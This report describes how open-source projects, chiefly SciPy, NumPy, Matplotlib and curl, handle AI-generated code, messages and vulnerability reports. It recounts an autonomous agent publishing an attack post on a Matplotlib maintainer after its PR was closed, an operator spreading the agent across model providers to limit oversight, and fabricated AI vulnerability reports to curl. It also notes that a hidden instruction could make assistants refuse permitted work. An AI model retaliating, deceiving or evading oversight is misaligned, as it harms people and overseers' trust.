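Matplotlib's rule on code is the most demanding. Contributors may ask a model for ideas, but they may not use it to solve a problem they couldn't solve on their own. SciPy only requires contributors to understand the finished patch, so someone can learn from a model's solution and then submit it. Maintainers can check a contributor's understanding by asking questions, but they have no way to find out what that person could have done without help.

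scikit-learn has tightened its rules over time. An earlier version of its guide asked contributors to "please" disclose AI use, and the current one requires it. Contributors must also say if a paid platform commissioned the work, because some platforms own whatever their workers produce, and the worker then can't license it to scikit-learn. The maintainers complain of daily reports from accounts that mostly want better contribution statistics. People could cause both problems without AI, but a model makes it much cheaper.

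### A borrowed policy

Developers had been discussing AI since at least February 2025 in *A policy on generative AI assisted contributions*, a thread on the shared forum. One SciPy developer opposed any use of generative AI, citing pending lawsuits and moral objections. The developer argued that accepting code from a model seemed inconsistent with the great care SciPy took over licences. The developer also thought SciPy would lose little by banning the tools, because its work was difficult and much of it consisted of discussing design, where the tools weren't yet strong.

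Another participant thought the disagreement was largely about values and wanted a document that set out the choices for all the libraries. Projects could do nothing for now, forbid generated code, or allow the tools and make contributors responsible for copyright. The participants reached no decision.

A SymPy maintainer described a more immediate problem. Novices were sending "vibe-coded" PRs, which a model had written with little human attention. There weren't many yet, but the maintainer didn't want to review them like a beginner's own weak patch, because the supposed author would probably just type any detailed explanation of the faults into the model.

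SymPy adopted an AI policy in early 2026. About a week later, Bowhay suggested that SciPy adopt it with light editing (*Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy*). AI-generated PRs were increasing, and he wanted to point to a rule when closing one instead of writing a new explanation each time. Reusing SymPy's text would also spare SciPy another long argument about wording.

A supporter added in a reply that AI tools had been hit and miss on a project as complex as SciPy six to twelve months earlier, but were now mostly correct on easy and medium tasks. The developer's year-old claim that SciPy would lose little from a ban was already out of date.

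SciPy credits SymPy's policy as a source for its own, and NumPy credits SciPy's. silx, a library for X-ray data, follows NumPy's policy but, like LLVM, also forbids using AI on easy issues. JuMP, a set of tools for mathematical optimisation in the Julia programming language, names SymPy and SciPy as inspirations for its *AI Policy*. It adds a warning that maintainers may close large PRs for features nobody has discussed, "even if they are correct and demonstrably useful". The wording of MNE-Python's policy closely matches scikit-learn's.

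This copying saves each project time and gives contributors who work on several libraries fewer rules to learn. But it also makes the number of libraries with similar policies weak evidence that the policies work. For example, SciPy adopted its text when SymPy had used it for about a week.

Most new SymPy PRs that week contained some statement about AI, but contributors often understated their use. One contributor declared that a person had written all the code and tests, then deleted their GitHub account when a maintainer pointed out that a model had obviously written the tests. The PR would have been fine with better tests. Later, according to *PR descriptions being deleted*, contributors commonly removed the disclosure section or the whole template. Bowhay still expected a policy to be useful even if nobody read it, because it would make closing PRs easier.

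### Why numerical code is a special case

Licences matter more for the scientific Python libraries than for most software. Like NetBSD, these libraries use permissive BSD licences and have to keep out code under stricter terms such as the GPL's. Scientific Python's *Community Considerations Around AI Contributions* (2026), by Stéfan van der Walt, says that someone who uses a model to correct spelling or reorganise tests is unlikely to break a licence, but that the risk is much higher when they use it to write a sophisticated algorithm that already exists in a GPL library.

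Copyright doesn't protect an algorithm, so anyone may read the published paper and write their own version. But a specialised method may have only two or three public implementations, which gives a model few examples to draw on. A participant in the forum discussion of van der Walt's post therefore suspected that a specific request for scientific code was more likely to produce a copy than a request for an ordinary business application. The participant cited requests for matrix code in the style of Tim Davis, a computer scientist who complained in 2022 that Copilot had reproduced large parts of his work. The suspicion is plausible but untested, as the participant acknowledged. MNE-Python addresses the same risk with a rule that contributors should check whether AI-assisted code reproduces passages from specialised algorithms.

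The other difficulty is that wrong results look like correct ones. A bug in a web page may stop a button from working, but a faulty numerical routine still returns a number, which a scientist may publish. For example, filtering a short stretch of a brain recording distorts the signal near its ends. An experienced analyst allows for this, but a script that ignores it still runs and produces a smooth curve.

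Tests catch only some of these errors. Suppose a routine finds the largest eigenvalues of a matrix *A*, where an eigenvalue is a number *λ* such that *Av* = *λv* for some nonzero vector *v*. A test can multiply *A* by *v* and compare the result with *λv*. But if the true eigenvalues are 10, 9 and 1 and the user asks for the largest two, a faulty routine could return 9 and 1, and both would pass. Someone has to know that the test must also check for missing eigenvalues.

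Van der Walt similarly argued that, in software generally, models work with limited context and can introduce subtle bugs that maintainers later have to fix. He quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who observed at the start of 2026 that models' mistakes had changed from simple syntax errors to conceptual ones like those of a hasty junior developer. Models have improved since then and should make fewer such errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to find, since reviewers tend to read less closely when most of what they see is correct.

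### The argument on NumPy's mailing list

On 6 February 2026, Cournapeau asked whether NumPy would accept AI-written code (*Current policy on AI-generated code in NumPy*, 2026). About 18 months earlier, he had started writing a replacement for ARPACK, an old Fortran library that finds eigenvalues of large matrices. He had used ChatGPT to survey the literature and explain an existing BSD-licensed implementation in Julia, but had written the Python himself. He believed he could now finish very quickly with AI, but he didn't want to "taint" the work and lose the chance of getting it into SciPy.

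Ilhan Polat, who had translated a great deal of SciPy's Fortran into C, replied that he wished he'd had the current models at the time. A few months earlier, he said, a model would pointlessly suggest running an automatic converter. Now a model could compile the code, run a tool that detects memory errors, and trace a fault to a particular line. In his example, the original Fortran read past the end of an array, and the model offered to fix the translation. Such a read can return whatever number is in memory, so a scientist might not notice the error.

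Polat's use of AI raises few licensing problems, because SciPy already has the code and a person can verify the fault. Cournapeau's case is harder. Ralf Gommers, who works on both NumPy and SciPy, advised him not to have a model write substantial parts of the algorithm, because so few people implement it that the copyright position was murky. Gommers saw no problem with generating error handling, routine code for connecting C to Python, or tests that follow a criterion the author has set. This advice leaves the mathematics to Cournapeau and partly addresses the testing problem, because he decides what a correct result is.

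Gommers supported permission on principle too. He thought that, as far as possible, a project should not tell people how they may contribute. In his view, arguments about AI's effect on the environment or on learning might be important, but they didn't settle whether someone could use a given tool for NumPy.

Matthew Brett agreed that a project could not prefer an AI tool merely because it uses less electricity, but he thought it could prefer tools that lead to better understanding. In his view, maintainers have a mandate to act only in the project's interests, and those include having capable maintainers in five or ten years. The project's interests are a narrower basis for a rule than Gentoo's ethical objections.

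Gommers called it presumptuous to decide how other people should learn. He wrote that NumPy wasn't a school and that the available studies were inconsistent and already dated. AI could give newcomers feedback that maintainers had no time to give, or write the internal documentation that experts had been too busy to write. Using the tools might become an essential skill for software jobs. A ban could also drive away new contributors who normally worked with AI.

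Van der Walt (2026) read Brett as asking only that the project warn people about the risk. He cited a new Anthropic paper that, by his account, found AI helped junior developers finish sooner but left them knowing less about the library they had used. This supports Brett on the effects of a single task, but it doesn't show what happens to someone who contributes to NumPy for a year. A volunteer who wants to understand the code also has different motives from a participant completing an assigned exercise.

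Allowing AI use also appealed to maintainers short of time. Van der Walt's blog post describes maintainers so overburdened by their libraries' success that they can't add features. He had been unimpressed by AI until a routine trial in December 2025, when an agent solved a coding task noticeably faster than before. He suggested that if models took over the chores, maintainers might return to the work that had attracted them, designing interfaces and implementing new methods. But he also quoted Brett's warning that NumPy and SciPy owed their success to people who enjoyed working together, and that losing this would make them lesser versions of company programming teams.

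Van der Walt told the list that he would be fine with having no rule and judging each contribution on its merits, although he found it useful to know when a tool had generated a significant part. Guidelines had once seemed unnecessary because nobody could produce a patch without understanding it. That was no longer true, and his own project, scikit-image, was drafting a short text asking contributors to disclose their use of AI, understand what they submit and respect licences. Without a rule, reviewers can use their judgement, but they have to justify each refusal from scratch, which Bowhay wanted to avoid.

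### What NumPy decided

On 4 March 2026 the NumPy steering council announced small changes to how the project handles contributions. The PR template would ask first-time contributors to introduce themselves and explain how they use NumPy, and the documentation would point to guidelines such as SciPy's. Contributors would tick one box to disclose AI use and another to take responsibility for releasing the code under NumPy's licence. The council would help with disputed cases, but it declined to rule for or against AI use because a policy could change more easily if reviewers made the decisions. Cock (2026), in *Biopython and AI PRs*, forwarded the announcement to the developers of Biopython, a biology library, and predicted that other Python projects would treat NumPy as a model.

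NumPy has since adopted a full policy. It allows AI, as Gommers wanted, but reviewers no longer have complete discretion, because the project rejects any PR without a disclosure. The policy differs from SciPy's in a few places. For example, it omits the warning that AI-generated code can be of low quality, which makes sense now that models often write good code. It doesn't forbid newcomers from letting a model do the work, provided they can explain the result.

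SciPy returned to that question some months after adopting its policy. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, Bowhay reported that new contributors were still giving an issue to a coding agent and immediately opening a PR. He said that reviewing these PRs felt like prompting the model through another person and hurt maintainers' morale. He proposed that first-time contributors write their code themselves. A supporter of the proposal quoted the policy of mypy, a Python type checker. That policy is neutral on AI in general, but mypy closes newcomers' PRs if a model mostly wrote them.

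One developer objected that some of SciPy's most valuable contributors contribute only once. Someone who packages SciPy for a Linux distribution may find a real problem, fix it and move on. Such people rarely read a project's rules before they start debugging, so they would have to redo finished work. The troublesome PRs came from people who wanted their name in the project's history. A scikit-learn developer preferred to ask whether a contributor had made an effort, and recalled spending an afternoon fixing two typos for his own first contribution. Motive and effort identify the problem better than Bowhay's rule does, but maintainers can check far more easily whether someone is new. SciPy's current policy has no special rule for newcomers.

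### Letting a model do the talking

All six libraries allow some AI-generated code but restrict AI-written communication. SciPy's policy gives the reason that developers who want to talk to a chatbot "can do so themselves", while scikit-learn's guide says that pasted AI text makes a contribution harder to assess. Reviewers read a description partly to learn what the contributor understood and why they chose one solution over another. If a model wrote the description from the code, reviewers learn little that the code didn't already show.

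silx's maintainers complain that such text is also very verbose. That complaint is losing force, since anyone can ask a current model to be brief. The loss of information about the contributor gets worse as models improve, because a fluent and accurate answer no longer suggests that the person sending it knows the subject.

Translation is the usual exception. haru-44 (2025), a SymPy contributor, relies on a language model to translate all their GitHub posts, and a complete ban would make such people write in a language they know badly. Matplotlib allows translation that stays close to the original wording. JuMP's developers suggest posting the original beside the translation, so that readers who know the original language can check what the person meant. They also accept a labelled AI summary if the contributor has first written a description unaided, so the reviewer gets both the person's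 reasoning and the model's tidier account. MNE-Python's rule doesn't mention an exception.

SymPy restricts how people report bugs, not how they find them. In June 2026, Ernest asked in *AI-assisted SymPy audit* whether the project wanted reports of bugs that AI had discovered and people had verified. Jason Moore, a SymPy maintainer, replied that it accepted reports of any bugs, however they were found, but expected human communication. Zig's rule is considerably stricter because it also rejects reports of bugs that a model found.

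Maintainers can struggle even to tell whether they are talking to a bot or a person. A SymPy maintainer complained in *I am concerned about LLM code in Python* that a bot had written the first comment on an issue, while later comments from the same account seemed to come from a person. The account belonged to people at a company who ran their own copy of SymPy, where bots worked with other bots and tagged the real maintainers. He thought he should be able to see which one he was addressing. A disclosure rule for PRs doesn't help much with this, because a bot may write one comment and a person the next.

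### The Matplotlib incident

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, found a way to make some of its code slightly faster. He wrote an issue describing the solution, with timings, and left the work for a beginner. He later explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that writing the issue took longer than making the change himself would have. Matplotlib, like LLVM, keeps such "good first issues" for newcomers.

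The events then ran as follows.

1. On 10 February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened PR 31132 to make the change. The description, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, cited timings of 20.63 millionths of a second before and 13.18 after in one case.
2. The same day, crabby-rathbun (2026), in *First Open Source Contribution*, reported that the automatic tests now passed. The post listed plans to wait for a review and look for more beginner issues.
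3. Shambaugh closed the PR because the account's website identified it as an AI agent and the issue was for human contributors.
4. On 11 February, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping, and linked to it from the closed PR.
5. Later it published an apology, which acknowledged that it had "crossed a line" and that Matplotlib's policy reserved the issue for new human contributors.

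The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act through its own accounts. Willison (2026) noted that the account's profile had crustacean emoji typical of OpenClaw agents.

The proposed change shows how numerical code can produce wrong results without raising an error. The PR replaced NumPy's `column_stack` function with `vstack` followed by a transpose, which swaps rows and columns. For simple lists of numbers, the results are identical. But for two tables, one with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the other with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the original function gives a first row of 1, 2, 5, 6, while the replacement gives 1, 3, 5, 7. Both results have the same shape, so the program continues with the wrong numbers. The agent initially replaced the function too widely, then narrowed the PR to cases it had checked and wrote in its blog post that mechanical replacements were dangerous.

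The code was perhaps acceptable by the end, and Shambaugh closed the pull request for a reason other than its quality. He argued that the teaching and community-building that beginner issues are meant for are wasted on a temporary agent. The agent's list of lessons is an odd reply to this, since software can store notes and use them later. But Matplotlib wanted a person who might eventually review other people's work, and nobody had offered to take on that role through the agent.

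In further discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged it from anyone. One reader commented that a human newcomer would have been annoyed too, and that rejecting the PR on those grounds could have avoided the dispute. Another answered that a person could have learned from the explanation. The first reader has a point about the wasted effort, but the maintainers decided this only after the PR was closed.

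It remains unclear how far a person directed the attack. Shambaugh considered that somebody might have told the agent to retaliate, either directly or in its "soul" file, which describes an OpenClaw agent's personality. He also considered that the behaviour might have emerged from general instructions to be helpful and have opinions, since the agent can edit that file itself. He thought the difference mattered little to the target, because one operator could run a hundred such agents either way.

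The operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's follow-up, *The Operator Came Forward*, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. They didn't explain why they left it running for six days after the attack. The account is weak evidence about the cause because it is anonymous and comes from the person responsible, but it does establish that someone could have stopped the agent.

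The attack partly succeeded. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its blog instead of his account or the full discussion. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations attributed to him that it later admitted AI had fabricated. Closing one PR thus took up several days of a volunteer's time and led to false statements about him that others could repeat.

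Matplotlib had a section called "Restrictions on Generative AI Usage" at the time. The section now has the milder title "Use of Generative AI" and lists acceptable uses, but it still forbids bots and agents from opening issues or PRs or posting comments.

### What works when nobody is watching

Rules against agents usually forbid only autonomous submission. SciPy, NumPy and JuMP let contributors generate code with an agent if a person checks it and submits the PR, and LLVM requires similar human approval. FiPy, a differential equation solver from the US standards institute NIST, also requires a person to oversee any reply an agent gives during review. These conditions give honest users a clear procedure, but they have no effect by themselves if an agent's operator has never read them and doesn't look at what the agent sends.

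Some projects therefore write to the agent directly. The source of scikit-learn's guide contains a note for AI tools that web browsers don't display, but that software reading the page's text can find. The note tells an AI assistant not to generate or suggest a PR, and to "instruct your user to engage manually". llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, and DSPy, a library for building software around them, also write instructions for agents.

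This can prevent a bad PR before it takes up any maintainer's time. An assistant that follows the instructions may also tell its user why it has stopped. Like the kernel's instructions to AI assistants, though, it works only if the software follows it. scikit-learn's hidden note is stricter than its visible policy, which accepts AI-assisted code that a person has reviewed and tested. An assistant might therefore refuse to help a careful contributor with permitted work.

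When Bowhay first proposed SciPy's policy, Polat urgently wanted instruction files for agents. Others pointed out that different tools read different files and that users have their own preferences. In the later debate, a participant said that people who read guidelines had never been the problem, and suggested having agents mark their own PRs so that software could filter them. A SciPy developer replied that it was still uncertain whether instruction files worked. Current models follow long instructions better than those of early 2026, so these files should now prevent careless contributions more often, though not those from an operator who deliberately overrides the instructions.

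Vitest, a JavaScript testing tool, automatically closes a suspected agent's PR unless a person replies. This clears abandoned agents' PRs from the queue without maintainers having to argue with anyone. A real newcomer can keep their PR open with a short message, though the PR may be closed if they are away or rarely check notifications. But agents can reply too. The agent crabby-rathbun responded to the closure of its PR with a link to an essay, so maintainers still have to judge whether a person wrote the reply.

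A SciPy developer suggested a bot that would close any PR without an AI disclosure. This would catch people who delete the PR template. But an agent can easily fill in the template, so the bot might close more PRs from forgetful humans than from autonomous agents.

Matplotlib, scikit-learn and MNE-Python all provide for account bans, which immediately stop an account that sends one PR after another, but only after it has started. MNE-Python's maintainers had reason to want a quick remedy. When Chaumon asked in *AI agents to work with MNE* about using agents for data analysis, a maintainer replied that a sharp rise in issues and PRs over about three months had overwhelmed the team. The maintainer thought a deadline for student applications to a summer coding programme might be partly responsible, so some of the rise probably came from people whom a ban on agents wouldn't affect.

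A ban doesn't stop the operator from opening another account, and it applies only to the site that imposes it. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia editors similarly banned an agent called Tom that had been writing articles. Tom could no longer reply on the site's discussion pages, but it then published several complaints on its own blog. Reporting an account to the hosting platform can achieve more than a project's own ban. GitHub hosted crabby-rathbun's blog, so it could remove both the account and the post attacking Shambaugh, while Matplotlib could only keep the agent out of its own repositories.

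## curl: from fabricated vulnerability reports to too many accurate ones

Matplotlib lost little by rejecting an agent's performance improvement, but a project that rejects a valid vulnerability report leaves its users exposed. Somebody therefore has to read every report, even if a model wrote it. At curl, the AI-written reports of 2024 and 2025 were mostly wrong and often invented. Since spring 2026 they have mostly been accurate, but there are so many that the maintainers find them harder to deal with than the earlier false ones.

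Many other programs use curl's library, libcurl, to transfer data. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and works on it full time, writes in *The pressure* that there are perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and other products. A team of seven experienced maintainers handles security reports, most of which have arrived through HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities. Nearly all the figures on curl come from Stenberg, but outsiders can check many of them because the project's policy is to publish every security report after dealing with it.

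A security report doesn't become part of the code, so the copyright arguments at NetBSD and QEMU don't apply to it. But curl can't filter reports with automated tests as it does PRs, because someone has to read a claim about mishandled memory to find out whether it is true.

### Reports before and after language models

curl began its bug bounty on HackerOne in April 2019, and the Internet Bug Bounty project paid the rewards. Stenberg (2022), in *This busy-loop is not a security issue*, counted 129 reports over two years, of which 17 described real vulnerabilities. The team could dismiss most of the rest fairly quickly.

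In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024), Stenberg compared the old junk reports to the stupidest kind of spam and warned that a new kind took longer to reject. On 28 December 2023, for example, a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. The report was in good English and proposed a fix, but within nineteen minutes Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the error. He asked where it was, received more invented details, and closed the report that afternoon.

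Even then he didn't reject reports just because they showed signs of AI, since people with poor English might use a model to describe a real flaw. He also expected that somebody would eventually build AI tools that could find vulnerabilities.

### A report in which nothing was real

On 4 May 2025, the HackerOne user evilginx reported to the curl project that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory and possibly run code on the user's machine (*HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, 2025). HTTP/3 is the newest version of the web's transfer protocol and divides a connection into numbered streams. In the supposed attack, the server made stream 3 depend on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3, which caused curl to loop until it crashed.

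The report looked thorough. It contained:

1. a patch that made aioquic, a real Python library, send the circular dependency;
2. a server program that filled many streams with the letter A and then triggered the fault;
3. a script that started the server and connected curl to it;
4. output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, in which curl crashed inside a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`;
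5. the value of a processor register after the crash, `0x4141414141414141`;
6. a rule for detecting the attack on a network, and advice on fixing the flaw.

An experienced reader would conclude from the register value that the server's data had overwritten curl's memory, because 41 is the hexadecimal code for the letter A.

None of this had happened. Stenberg's slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, include an "anatomy of a slop report" whose unnamed example closely matches this one. He lists a nonexistent function, a made-up debugger session, a crash that doesn't occur and invented register contents. According to Slashdot's *Curl Battles Wave of AI-Generated False Vulnerability Reports*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, this report pushed him "over the limit".

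A careful reader could have become suspicious without running anything. The debugger output appears under the heading "Expected Output", which suggests that nobody had observed it. A comment gives the number of streams as 100, but the loop below it opens 50. The patch labels the two versions of the file it changes "1a2b3c4" and "d4e5f6a", which look like placeholders. Other mistakes are obvious only to a specialist. ngtcp2 is a real library, but it handles the layer beneath HTTP/3, and a related library handles HTTP/3 itself. HTTP/2 let streams depend on each other, but the final HTTP/3 standard left that feature out.

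In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that each report occupied three or four team members for half an hour to three hours apiece, so rejecting one could take 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Stenberg could manage losing three hours, but he pointed out that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl.

### Questions, bans and ridicule

In May 2025, Stenberg announced in a post quoted by Willison that everyone reporting a vulnerability to curl would have to say whether they had used AI. Those who said yes should expect follow-up questions that tested for "actual intelligence". The project would instantly ban anyone who submitted what the team judged to be AI slop. Stenberg added that curl had not yet seen a valid security report made with AI's help.

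Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in his weekly email of 9 May 2025 that the project had received 32 reports so far that year, of which two described real vulnerabilities and six were clearly AI slop. He wrote that the underlying problem was how little effort it took to submit a report compared with dismissing one, rather than AI itself.

The bans did not stop the reports. A banned user could open another account, and HackerOne's reputation scores mattered only to users with a reputation to lose. Stenberg also kept a public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which grew from 21 entries in July to 36 by late November. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes curl's later warning to reporters that it would "ridicule you in public" for wasting its time.

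Ridicule, like a ban, hardly affects someone with a disposable account. It is also harsh on people who mean well, and Stenberg believed many of these reporters thought they were helping. The disclosure question depended on honest answers, and the team would learn little from it now that nearly every report involves AI.

People often suggested charging a small fee for each report. Stenberg thought this would reduce the number of reports but considered it hostile for an open project. Handling international payments and refunds would also be a burden, and some people with real findings would be unable or unwilling to pay.

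### The end of the bounty

By September 2025 curl was receiving three or four vulnerability reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). In one December week, twelve arrived on HackerOne and the team confirmed none of them. Stenberg complained in his weekly email of 20 December 2025 that he seemed to have done nothing but handle reports all week. AI was also finding real flaws by then. In his 13 December email, he noted that AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication. By January he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish news report that Tsai quotes.

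In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the programme would stop on 31 January. It had yielded 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. But the share of reports that the team confirmed had fallen from above 15% to below 5% since the start of 2025. Stenberg blamed AI slop, worse reports from people, and reporters who fought to have a finding classed as critical but wouldn't help fix it.

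The project also moved its reporting to GitHub, which was a mistake. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg explained that GitHub emailed the full text of each secret report and gave the team no way to publish rejected ones, label slop or discuss a report without the reporter seeing the discussion. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

### How far money was to blame

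curl's notice about the closure, which TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes, said that a bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. Stenberg also suspected that money was a big part of the explanation.

The HackerOne comparison he published does not fully support this. It compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Over four quarters, curl's report volume rose sharply while theirs mostly stayed flat or fell slightly. Since they all paid bounties, the existence of a reward can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that curl is written in C, where memory errors are easy to allege. Ten of the 36 titles on Stenberg's slop list contain the word "overflow". But Ruby's interpreter is also largely C, and Stenberg regarded the cause as an open question.

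The effect of ending the rewards is also hard to isolate. Reports fell in February, but curl had ended the rewards and changed platforms on the same day. In an email of 12 February 2026, Stenberg was cautious about the drop for that reason and mentioned that AI slop had already reached the new inbox. When curl went back to HackerOne in March, still without paying rewards, the volume of reports rose above its old level, but few fabricated reports returned. Asked in April what he had changed to get better reports, Stenberg replied under his username that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" (bagder, 2026).

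Other projects' experience supports that answer. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg lists 28 projects whose developers told him they were seeing the same rise in good reports, including Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and Ruby. He polled them informally on social media, so developers who had seen the rise were more likely to reply. Still, so many projects are unlikely to have changed their rewards at about the same time. Money probably attracted some of the fabricated reports, but it clearly wasn't needed to sustain the volume of reports, and better models seem to have done more to end the fabricated ones.

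### Fewer false reports, more work

By April 2026 the team was again confirming about 15% or 16% of reports as vulnerabilities. It had to read about seven reports to find one real vulnerability, down from 20 when the rate was 5%. But the number of reports grew faster than the confirmation rate.

The table is based on Stenberg's figures and an assumption that each report takes the team four hours in total, near the low end of his range. The October row is also based on the assumptions that 15% of reports are confirmed and that about ten arrive each day for a full week. Stenberg described that daily rate over a weekend and the days after it.

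| | First half of 2025 | April 2026 | A week in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 2 | 8.4 | 70 |
| Confirmed share | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Reports read per real vulnerability | 20 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Real vulnerabilities a week | 0.1 | 1.3 | 10.5 |
| Hours of assessment a week | 8 | 34 | 280 |

From the first column to the second, the team's reading becomes three times as productive, but the hours rise more than fourfold. The 280 hours in the last column would require a 40-hour week from every member of the team, and several of them do not work on curl full time.

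Even this understates the increase in work, because good reports take longer to process. Before 2024, about a third of reports described a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, and the team could close the rest. In 2026 nearly 60% have described one or the other, including about 43% that described ordinary bugs. Each confirmed vulnerability also requires a patch, a search for the version that introduced it, a detailed public advisory and a CVE. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing an issue takes hours to days, while fixing it is usually quick.

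Several people often run similar tools on the same code, so the team also receives detailed duplicate reports. Searching for flaws now costs far less than checking the reports. In his slides, Stenberg cites an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000 in wages, not including the cost of any fixes.

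In late April curl published eight CVEs with a single release, the most since its first security audit in 2016, according to Stenberg's (2026) weekly email. That month he predicted close to 50 CVEs for the year. By his email of 5 June 2026, the projection had risen to about 60.

In May Stenberg wrote that every vulnerability found in curl in the past few years had been of low or medium severity, and that the project had published its latest high-severity one in October 2023. He didn't rule out another. That is a good reason to keep reading the reports, because nobody can know in advance which one will reveal a serious flaw.

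### The strain on the team

In January, before the flood of accurate reports, Stenberg wrote that the time wasted on slop was "hampering our will to live". In an email of 18 April 2026, when a new report was arriving every 20 hours on average, he called the accurate reports "a better load to suffer under, but a load it is".

By late May he was spending almost all his working time on security reports, and he was no longer so calm about it. He was working more than his usual 50 hours a week, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He worried about his colleagues and thought he might soon have to cut back. He wrote that "all we can do is swim, there are no life boats for us". The team felt it had to keep pace with the reports because a growing list of possible vulnerabilities takes a mental toll even before anyone reads them.

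In early June 2026, Stenberg apologised to curl's mailing list for not having merged more of the waiting PRs. Security work had kept him from reviewing them. The workload therefore affects contributors whose changes have nothing to do with security or AI, as well as the maintainers. A week later, on 12 June, he reported by email that eighteen vulnerabilities were awaiting publication, up from thirteen.

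curl belongs to no company or umbrella organisation, and Stenberg wanted companies that use it to buy support contracts, which would pay for more developers. Some already do, which lets a few people work on curl full time, but he didn't expect much to change. He admitted envying projects that once shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them got funding and staff afterwards. In May he wrote that it was already a little late for money to help in the short term.

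When he announced new rules in October, he described all the key maintainers as overloaded and "brought to the brink of what we can muster". This is mainly his own account of the team, and he does more of the work than anyone else, but the backlog, delayed PRs and published vulnerabilities are consistent with it.

### Why curl cannot ignore the reports

Opponents of AI often advise Stenberg to ignore the slop, by which they mean anything made with AI. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that curl had received hundreds of reports over the past few months and AI had played some part in every one, so ignoring AI-assisted reports would mean ignoring nearly everything. Invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. The remaining ones were too long, but they typically described something real.

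His main argument is that a flaw is just as dangerous to users if AI found it, so leaving it unfixed because of an objection to AI would betray them. curl has no legal obligation to most users, but its reputation would suffer if it stopped fixing these flaws, and some maintainers sell support contracts that require them to deliver secure releases.

The case for accepting AI-generated vulnerability reports is harder to answer than the case for accepting AI-written code. If Zig rejects a correct patch, its users are no worse off and a maintainer can write the change later, but if curl rejects a correct vulnerability report, the flaw remains and an attacker with a similar model may find it too. An ethical objection to AI companies might justify not using their tools, but it doesn't settle what a maintainer should do with a report that somebody has already sent.

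The argument is strongest for flaws that could hurt someone. Many of the new reports are about odd combinations of options that no application is likely to use, or about faults that would happen every time, so a programmer would notice them during testing. Stenberg thinks treating these as vulnerabilities helps no users and makes work for everyone who has to respond to the announcement.

### Minor vulnerabilities in public

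On 26 October, curl began asking people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as public GitHub issues, as Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). High and critical ones stay private on HackerOne until a release fixes them. Anyone unsure of the severity can report on HackerOne, where the team will judge it. If the team decides a problem is minor, it asks the reporter to resubmit it on GitHub, then closes and publishes the original report.

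This abandons the usual secrecy for most reports, because the team could quickly tell that over 90% of submissions were below high severity. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess problems, fix them and write the advisories. He had also noticed that whenever curl published a batch of vulnerabilities, researchers ran the fixes through their models to look for mistakes or similar flaws nearby. If they can see a fix earlier, they may find such problems before the release.

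He concedes several drawbacks:

- The amount of work per report does not shrink. At best, more people share it.
- Attackers can read about a flaw sooner and have slightly longer to exploit it before users get the fixed version.
- Somebody might publish a serious flaw in the belief that it is minor. He considers this unlikely because reporters almost never understate a problem, and people could already post flaws publicly by mistake.

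The longer window for attackers is the most serious of these. curl's April and June releases were eight weeks apart, so a public flaw could go several weeks without a fixed release, and many users update much later. But secrecy protects users less than it used to, because if several researchers independently find the same flaw with AI, an attacker can probably find it too. That makes the trade-off reasonable for flaws that are hard to exploit, but less so for medium-severity ones, which curl defines as easier to trigger or involving more widely used features.

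The new process could also fail to attract help, because experienced outsiders may not want to review hundreds of trivial faults for free. The same seven people would then do the work in public.

### A stricter bar, and two pull requests each

The team considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but the CVE system has an appeals process. If curl refused to give a real vulnerability a CVE, somebody else could assign one, and the project would have to deal with an announcement it hadn't written. Instead, Stenberg intends to reject more reports because the problem doesn't hurt any users or existing applications. If there is something to fix, the maintainers still fix it as an ordinary bug, but without an advisory or a CVE that would alarm users.

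curl's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also asks people to explain a problem briefly in their "own human voice" instead of pasting a long AI explanation. Length had become a frequent complaint, and Stenberg mentioned a 736-line report in an email of 27 December 2025. He doesn't object to attaching the full AI report if a person first writes a short paragraph on what is wrong. The scientific Python libraries restrict AI-written messages for a similar reason, but curl asks for clarity without banning AI text.

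Pull requests became a problem later than security reports. In January Stenberg wrote that curl had seen no flood of bad PRs, and in his slides of 6 October he still said that only vulnerability reports had surged. In an email of 24 October 2026, he described a steep rise over the previous month in PRs made at least partly with AI. Some were poor, and many came with what he called word salad instead of an explanation. He suspected that some contributors didn't understand what their agents had produced.

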